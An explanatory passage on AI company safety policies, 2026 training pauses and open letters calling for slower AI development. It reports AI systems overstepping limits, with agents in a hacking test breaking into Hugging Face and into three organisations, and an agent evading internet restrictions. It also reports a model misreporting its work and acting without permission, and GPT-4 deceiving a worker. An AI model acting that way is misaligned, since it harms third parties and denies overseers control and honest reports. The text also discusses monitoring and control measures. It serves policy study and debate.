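The directors of an ordinary company have legal duties to its shareholders, who can replace them. Karnofsky worried that shareholders might sue a company for holding back a profitable but dangerous model. He suggested that companies become public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh the public good against profit, or put a nonprofit in control. He also advised them to choose employees and investors who would accept a costly decision, and to warn them that they might face one.

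OpenAI already had a nonprofit in control, and in November 2023 its board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power that Karnofsky recommended but lacked the support of the staff, so the episode supports his advice about expectations more than his advice about legal structure. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in 2025, with its nonprofit still formally in control. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. The change is weak evidence about how OpenAI will behave, but it removes a phrase that critics could have held against the company.

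Karnofsky also asked companies to work out in what circumstances they would stop training more powerful models, whom they would tell, and when they would go to the government. They could publish the answers as commitments, which he thought should generally be non-binding because nobody could predict the future well enough to write good binding ones. A non-binding commitment might still lead a company to choose safety over profit when the two conflicted.

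#### Caution with publicity

Karnofsky wrote that "the fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers a lab is putting out, the better." He put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at 10% or more, and wanted time for research, security and standards to catch up. Some people said it was too late to avoid hype, but he answered that the media would move on and that investment could still grow a great deal. Others said hype would teach the public about the risks, but he expected most people to learn only that AI was powerful and that they should build it first.

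Companies largely ignored this request. OpenAI released GPT-4 within a month, and Anthropic later raised $65 billion in a single funding round. The request also conflicted with another item on the list, a tension Karnofsky called a tightrope. He wanted careful companies to succeed at raising money and hiring, and impressive demonstrations help with both.

Karnofsky was less enthusiastic about some things companies presented as good for society, such as blocking pornography, releasing models openly and urging governments to pay more attention to AI. When he posted the list on LessWrong, a reader, Sam Ward, disagreed with him about governments. Ward thought the technology industry's habit of playing down government involvement made no sense for AGI. Karnofsky's plan for standards ended in regulation, so at some point companies or their critics would have to get governments interested.

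### How a threshold policy works

In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to turn the request for standards into company policies. He recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policies were meant to build agreement about which abilities were dangerous, try out measures that governments could later require, and press companies to finish their safeguards on time. He did not expect the policies to lead to a substantial voluntary pause.

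Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind in May 2024. They work roughly like this:

1. The company chooses a threshold, such as the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and decides what safeguards a model with that ability would need.
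2. It tests its models at set intervals during development.
3. It compares the results with the threshold, leaving a margin for abilities that the tests missed.
4. If a model has reached the threshold, or the company cannot rule this out, it adds the safeguards.
5. If the safeguards are not ready, it delays the release or stops training.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that the tests have to draw out everything a model can do. A model that refuses to discuss weapons may still be able to explain how to make them, and a user may find a way round the refusal. OpenAI therefore planned to train copies of its models on dangerous tasks before testing them, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an outline on the EA Forum.

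OpenAI also planned to test at least once for every doubling of effective computing power, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months. It later extended the interval to six months because it found that frequent rounds of testing were crowding out more thorough ones.

The companies assess their own work. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on LessWrong, describes how each of the three companies refers difficult cases to its own councils, executives or board. An executive who wants to release a model may therefore help decide whether it exceeds the limits in the company's safety plan.

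In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish policies of this kind before the next summit, in February 2025. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such policies in early 2026. By that count, at least eight of the 20 signatories had no comparable policy, and nobody had the power to penalise them.

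### The threshold Anthropic reached

In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest model would not help people produce chemical or biological weapons, so it applied the next set of safeguards in its policy. These included classifiers, programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January to work mainly on the policy, believed the company would not have put these safeguards in place without it. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate, and the policy gave them a common goal.

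He was less sure about security. The policy led Anthropic to limit how fast data could leave its network, which makes it harder to steal large files such as model weights. He thought this was a reasonable use of effort, but worried that the company had neglected many smaller, duller improvements.

The case also exposed a weakness in the whole approach, because a company may be unable to tell how dangerous its models are. When Anthropic (2026) announced its 2026 revision, it explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. A company can respond by adding safeguards, but it is hard to persuade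 rivals and governments to act on a danger that the company cannot confirm.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Until 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It removed that language in the version of 24 February 2026. Karnofsky, who had earlier asked companies to plan when they would stop, led the rewrite.

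The most demanding safeguards in the old policy would have had to withstand attacks by governments. Anthropic cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable governments was not currently possible. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. He wrote that Anthropic could meet the requirements in that time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by doing something equally drastic, and he thought it would be a mistake to do this alone.

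Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) called this a collective action problem. If one company stops while others go on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do research on the best models. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the existing safeguards and adds public goals for safety work, along with reports every three to six months on the risks of its models. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year:

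- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

Neither promise applies if one careless rival is close behind, which is what people usually have in mind when they talk about an AI race.

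#### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, pointed out that Anthropic's old policy had always allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. The first version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, but a later version allowed it whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Many people had understood Anthropic's policy as a binding commitment. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said Anthropic employees had told him so on more than a dozen occasions. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving this impression, but denied that he had ever relied on a voluntary pause. Several of his earlier articles support him, since they mention escape clauses and the hope of regulation,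 but they don't show what Anthropic's staff told other people. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treated the change in policy as a matter of trust, and noted that Karnofsky had not been at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

Karnofsky also argued that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to stop for years, its staff had a strong reason to conclude that the model had not. This is plausible, but any rule with real consequences creates a similar incentive. A common remedy is to let someone independent decide, but the new policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

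Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not keep. They still feared that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding similar reports. They also thought that if only regulation could solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for it. In 2026 Amodei did ask for mandatory outside testing, and in a September essay on slowing the pace of AI he promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July.

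### The stops of 2026

Five months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, companies began to stop anyway. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

| When | Who | What stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
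| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, for longer | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a new model had critical hacking abilities |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training, for several weeks | The three breaches |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | An agent evaded internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot |
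| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| By November | Anthropic | The start of training for new advanced models, for six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the August stop at OpenAI followed both the attack and preliminary evidence that the Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI then applied its strictest controls to Astra and extended its monitoring. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the work. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The threshold policy therefore had some effect, but because the attack came first, nobody can tell whether the policy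 alone would have led OpenAI to stop.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from public release. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In 2023 Karnofsky had suggested judging such decisions by asking whether a company that only wanted commercial success might have done the same. Such a company might have withheld Astra too, since customers do not want an agent that lies about its work, and Altman himself described the decision as normal business. The training pauses are harder to explain by commercial motives, although a company whose agents break into other people's computers also faces legal risk.

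Anthropic's six-week delay is the clearest case of stopping in advance. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek InfoCom article that draws on TechCrunch, reported Anthropic's statement that it had decided on the delay independently of any safety incident. That is the company's own account, and it came after a summer of incidents at both companies.

These pauses show that companies will sometimes slow down while their rivals continue. They do not refute Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge, which was about pauses that might last years. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival can stop for six weeks and keep half its lead, but if it stops for two years and the rival doesn't, it ends up 21 months behind. OpenAI also complained about the burden of its September pause, and News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve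 human control* (2026) reported that it used this burden to argue for common standards.

Most of the stops also came after something had gone wrong. That can work well for accidents that people can recover from, since developers learn from each one what to fix, but it offers no protection if the first accident is catastrophic. In 2023 Karnofsky asked companies to decide beforehand when to stop, to guard against that case, but there are few examples of companies stopping before something went wrong.

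### Safety cases and common limits

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to justify a training run before continuing it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models should require structured safety documents, which should ideally become safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries, such as nuclear power, already use safety cases.

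A threshold policy lets a company continue until testing finds a danger. A safety case requires the company to show that continuing is safe, so ambiguous evidence counts against it. In OpenAI's version, the argument has to cover how the company trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. A colleague then looks for mistakes and writes a dissent, and the training team has to reply. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, training stops automatically.

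Giving each reviewer a veto makes it easier to stop training, but all the reviewers work for OpenAI, whereas a nuclear operator has to convince a regulator. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines also cover only training, not the use of a finished model. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, said the company had introduced them and now required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

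OpenAI then asked its rivals to accept limits too. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers agree not to pass a certain level of ability until they could monitor their models better. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) explains that he wanted to base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens, or pieces of words, where the model gave the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

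perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, the same as a random guess among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor scores 1. The measure is convenient because developers can calculate it early and often, but InfoCom reported that Pachocki himself accepted two problems with it. Scores are hard to compare between companies. They also miss improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

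Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported common limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that people might lose control of even a well-aligned system if it far exceeded their understanding. They did not say who would enforce the limits.

The companies already had one agreement with the American government, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September. It relies on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord covers more of the leading American companies than any one company's policy could, which helps with their fear of falling behind. But a company that suspects a rival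 of cheating can still rely on little except the rival's reputation.

### What became law

Some of the requests of 2023 are now legal duties:

- European Union: since 2 August 2025 the AI Act has required companies to test their most powerful general-purpose models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later.
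- California: since 1 January 2026 a law known as SB 53 has covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks.
- New York: the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places similar duties on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

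Karnofsky's hope that company standards would turn into law therefore partly came true. Anthropic and GovAI's researchers both credit the voluntary policies with shaping these laws. The laws cover standards, security and reporting, but do not require companies to do more alignment research or avoid publicity.

The rules also contain little about stopping. The European code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closest. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they judge that themselves, and Meta refused to sign. In California a company can be penalised for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a separate compliance document for its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) also published one, and explained that some of its internal practices go beyond the law. A regulator can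 enforce the compliance documents, but the companies can rewrite the policies that contain their more ambitious promises. Even for breaches of the legal framework, California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that can raise $65 billion in one funding round.

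## Open letters for a pause or a slower pace, 2023 to 2026

For most of the time since 2000, people who worried about AI rarely asked anyone to slow it down. Yudkowsky argued against delay in 2001, Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, and Muehlhauser wrote "Or not?" beside the idea of a ban. The scientists who signed the 2015 letter asked only for more research. Between March 2023 and September 2026, five prominent appeals warned about the dangers of advanced AI, and four asked for ways to slow or stop its development.

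### Why so few people had asked

Three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Katja Grace, who also led the surveys of AI researchers, tried to explain this reluctance in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She had noticed a double standard among her colleagues, who were willing to spend 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence but thought it unrealistic to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. She had no firm view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI was wise, but she wanted people to think about slowing it before dismissing the idea.

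Grace listed technologies that people had held back over worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering, in answer to the many people who assumed that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Commercial pressure can also be weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

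These examples show that restraint sometimes happens. They are weaker evidence about AI, because few of these technologies attracted as much investment as AI does now, and several countries built nuclear weapons despite the danger.

Others feared losing the goodwill of AI researchers. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quoted, expected a campaign for regulation to fail and to make those researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Grace replied that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that the median researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10%. She also objected to people calling it "defecting" to campaign against their friends' work. Safety advocates might be punished for asking for caution, she wrote, but that did not make it a betrayal. She added that people outside the AI safety community could ask for it instead.

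She also disagreed that the case was too complicated for the public. She had often discussed AI risk with taxi drivers and other strangers without any trouble, and some of them were already worried. Her evidence was anecdotal, but later polls also found widespread concern.

### When is it worth racing?

The most common objection was that if careful developers slowed down, careless ones would win. Grace examined this with a simple two-player game. A player who builds the technology loses one unit. A player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, unless the technology causes a disaster, in which case both lose ten. The table gives one player's average result.

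| | Both build | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of disaster | −1 | 9 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% risk | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| Certain disaster | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

With no risk of disaster, building is better whatever the rival does, so this is an ordinary arms race. If disaster is certain, building is always worse. At a 50% risk, each player does best by doing whatever the other does. If the risk is p, a player who builds gets 9 − 20p on average if the rival doesn't build, and −1 − 10p if the rival does. Building is therefore always better when the risk is below 45%, and never better when it is above 90%.

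Few people think the risk is as high as 45%, so with these numbers most of them should race. But Grace made up the numbers, and pointed out that the loss from human extinction is far more than ten times the price of building AI. If a disaster counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the lower threshold falls to about 8%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should then hold back if the rival will, and build if the rival won't. The outcome in that case depends a good deal on whether each side can find out what the other is doing.

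Grace also tried a model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, an unsafe AGI had only a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe, the opponent was racing with no regard for safety, and half of one player's safety work also helped the other. The player's best choice was to work only on safety, even though this meant certainly losing the race, because it made the winner's AI much safer. Grace thought these models were probably not very good, but better than the intuition that a rival is always a reason to hurry.

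Her suggestions ranged from not working on more powerful AI to limiting the supply of chips. Laboratories could agree in advance when to stop certain research, and journals could confirm that a result was correct without publishing the details. She thought restraint could spread through stigma and similar local laws, without a world government. Many people in AI safety took up slowing AI as a goal soon afterwards, though ChatGPT's success makes it hard to tell how much her essay contributed.

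### Six months without larger models

A week after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. The laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. The letter also called for new regulators, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

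The Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures when the letter came out, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 30,000. Some early names were false because the letter leaked before the Institute had a way to check them. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he wanted a complete shutdown.

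No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, the same year.

#### What counted as more powerful

"More powerful than GPT-4" was hard to define. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a limit on the computing power used in training, which most researchers considered a good guide to a model's abilities. But OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so outsiders could only estimate where the limit would fall. By the end of 2024 developers were matching GPT-4 with much less computing power, so a fixed limit would have needed regular revision, though it could still have worked for six months.

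#### Rivals and China

The Institute answered the worry about other countries by saying that six months was too short for them to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. The first answer was reasonable in 2023 but is weaker now, because the researchers who met in Singapore in 2026 put the best freely downloadable models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The second answer persuades only people who already think the risk is high, as in Grace's game.

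A developer keeps its lead much longer if it slows down than if it stops. A developer that is a year ahead of a rival moving at the same speed would lose its whole lead in a year if it stopped. If it slowed to three-quarters of that speed, it would lose three months of its lead each year and stay ahead for four years. It may stay ahead even longer if the rival depends on copying its work.

#### Stored-up computing power

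Another objection is that a pause on training does not stop factories from making chips. If the computing power used in the largest training runs normally quadruples each year, a company could double the size of its runs as soon as a six-month pause ended, or make them 16 times as large after a two-year pause. People would then face a big jump in ability without any experience of the systems in between. Altman had made a related argument a month before the letter, writing in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that starting sooner might make progress more gradual.

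Even with the jump, no system would arrive earlier than it would have without a pause, so safety researchers would still gain time. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train larger models. But the objection has some force against a long pause. Such a pause would be safer if it also limited the supply of chips or required companies to scale up their training runs gradually afterwards. The objection is less convincing from people who also want to make many more chips, as Altman does.

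#### Harms that already existed

The first work the letter cited was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues about the harms of large language models. Within days the four published a reply. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling AI-generated text and images, but objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds", which they thought exaggerated what the systems could do and distracted people from the companies responsible for harm that was already happening. They wanted regulation to address the exploitation of workers, the unauthorised use of people's data, and the concentration of power in a few companies.

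The Institute replied that people could work on both present and future harms, and that it had supported European AI laws and arms control for autonomous weapons. This is a good answer where one law helps with both, as a duty to disclose how a model was trained might. But the pause would have done nothing for people whom existing systems had treated unfairly, because it would have left those systems in use. Politicians also have limited time, so working on a moratorium leaves them less for addressing discrimination.

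#### What the time was for

Amodei, who did not sign the letter, later gave a different reason for rejecting it. In 2026 he wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful AI. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

This is a fair criticism of pausing to do alignment research. It applies less well to the letter's other aims, since regulators and auditors need years to prepare, and Amodei was still asking for mandatory audits in 2026. The models of 2023 were also not entirely harmless. The Institute pointed to a test in which GPT-4, prompted by researchers, tricked a worker into solving an online puzzle meant to keep out bots.

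### One sentence about extinction

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not specify any action and was not addressed to anyone in particular.

This made the statement easier to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the signatories, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. No leader of Meta had signed. Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers.

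The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A company that says its product could be as dangerous as nuclear war also implies that the product is extremely powerful, and strict rules may hurt small competitors more than large companies. But Hinton had just left Google to speak freely, and many of the academics who signed had nothing to sell. The suspicion is a reason to examine companies' proposals closely, but it is little evidence about whether the danger is real.

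Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in a speech to the European Parliament that September. In November Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. ChatGPT and the pause letter had already drawn governments' attention to AI, but the statement made it respectable for them to talk about catastrophic harm.

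### A prohibition with no end date

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a more ambitious request. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Unlike a six-month pause, which would end regardless of what had been learned, the ban would last until those who wanted superintelligence had convinced scientists and the public.

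The statement calling for a ban on superintelligence did not specify who would impose it, how many scientists make a consensus, or how anyone would recognise the forbidden research. Such research is hard to recognise because a company developing superintelligence would do so by improving the same general models that it sells. Russell, who signed the statement, said it was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. His description sounds more moderate than the text, which uses the word "prohibition".

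The signatories differed widely in their politics. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) mentioned Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, alongside the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did evangelical leaders and the Pope's adviser on AI. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. The Institute's website has since shown more than 134,000 signatures, but no country has adopted the ban.

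#### What the polls found

The Institute published a poll of Americans on the same day. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 73% wanted robust regulation, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because someone who rejects unregulated development may still want superintelligence soon. The 64% figure is a better measure of support for the ban.

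Other polls also found majorities in favour of caution. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov found that 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. That May, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of respondents thought AI threatened humanity's future. But agreeing with a pollster requires no sacrifice, so these figures do not show how many people would change their vote over AI or accept slower progress in medicine. When AI became an election issue in November 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026) reported that data centres were a core issue for many voters, but people who object to a data centre near their home may have no opinion on superintelligence.

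### The employees' letter of July 2026

The next appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from inside the companies. It warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. Every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had a way to slow them all down together. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means to do so.

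Careful wording helped attract signatures. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that the employees were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown, and did not have to endorse any particular account of the danger. Even sympathetic readers could miss the distinction between preparation and an immediate slowdown. CNN ran Gold's (2026) report on the letter under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

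More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. An early count found 546 at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff as listed on LinkedIn. Senior people were much more likely to sign, and those who did included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory. Mowshowitz noticed hardly any signatories from Musk's company. The signatures of 4% of staff across the three companies don't show what the rest thought, and some who didn't sign may have agreed but worried about their jobs.

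OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Altman said in an interview that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

### Amodei's three steps

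In September, Amodei (2026) asked for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and that in the attack on Hugging Face a large group of agents had pursued a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, without halting training, and thought that even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk.

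He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, examine how it trains its models, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need the government's help, because some agreements between competitors could be illegal.
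3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other is complying.

Anthropic promised to take the first step alone. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also expressed support, but neither committed his company to a particular limit in his reply.

#### Can anyone check?

The first step is meant to solve the problem in Grace's game, where each player will hold back only if the other does. Bank supervisors who work inside large banks provide a precedent. An outsider can estimate the size of a training run from a data centre's chips and electricity, but cannot easily see whether a company is using the chips to train a new model or to serve customers. Someone inside can check by reading the records and talking to the engineers.

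The evaluators still depend on the company to let them in and show them everything, unless a law requires it. They also cannot check a Chinese laboratory from San Francisco. For that, the American and Chinese governments would need inspectors or devices in the chips, like those Hibbard proposed in 2003. Both governments would have to accept some risk of exposing military and commercial secrets.

In a longer reply, Musk said that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would prevent some misuse, but it would not address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

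#### Who gains?

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a public share sale and xAI had raised $20 billion. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentioned the theory that the essay was marketing for the share sale, though he chose to take Amodei at his word. He also thought only Anthropic and OpenAI were really competing at the frontier and, if so, a shared limit on the pace of development could protect their lead.

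Amodei partly answered this by accepting costs. On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay. Outside evaluators had also started work there. Neither fact rules out commercial motives, since a reputation for safety attracts customers and staff. Letting people outside the industry set the limits would protect better against self-interest, and Amodei did ask for laws.

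*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined those laws, proposing risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The fifth principle was to control the pace of the most advanced AI in general. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it, and a regulator could block a dangerous release.

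Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believed it was possible to build AI safely. Mowshowitz rejected that optimism in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thought Anthropic's best practices were still far from good enough, so its success would push rivals to race to superintelligence without making them nearly safe enough.

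### How the requests compare

| Appeal | Exact request | Addressed to | Signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, pause letter | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | AI laboratories, then governments | Over 30,000, including Bengio, Russell and Musk | No leading laboratory announced a pause |
| May 2023, extinction statement | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Nobody in particular | Over 350 at launch, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis | Political leaders began to discuss the risk |
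| October 2025, superintelligence statement | Ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Nobody in particular | Over 134,000, including Hinton, Bannon and Rice | No country adopted the ban |
| July 2026, employees' letter | Develop the means to slow automated AI research | The American government | Over 1,200 employees of AI companies | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
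| September 2026, Amodei's essay | Admit evaluators, agree on limits, then seek a global agreement | AI companies and governments | Amodei alone | OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, and Trump rejected a slowdown |

The heads of the leading companies signed the statement that contained no specific demands of them, but did not sign the call for a ban. By 2026 they were willing to support more, but wanted any slowdown to bind their competitors too. The public appeals contained larger demands and drew more signatures, but few signatories could carry them out.

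### What citizens could do

Grace had suggested that someone unable to slow AI directly might talk to people who could. She listed television appearances, opinion articles, science fiction, and helping worried people to organise. Campaign groups soon suggested simpler tasks.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. It wants an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful AI systems until people can build them safely and under democratic control. Its volunteers protest peacefully, often outside AI companies, and held their first protest outside Microsoft's Brussels office in May 2023. PauseAI also asks supporters to write to politicians, sign petitions, join a local group and talk to friends.

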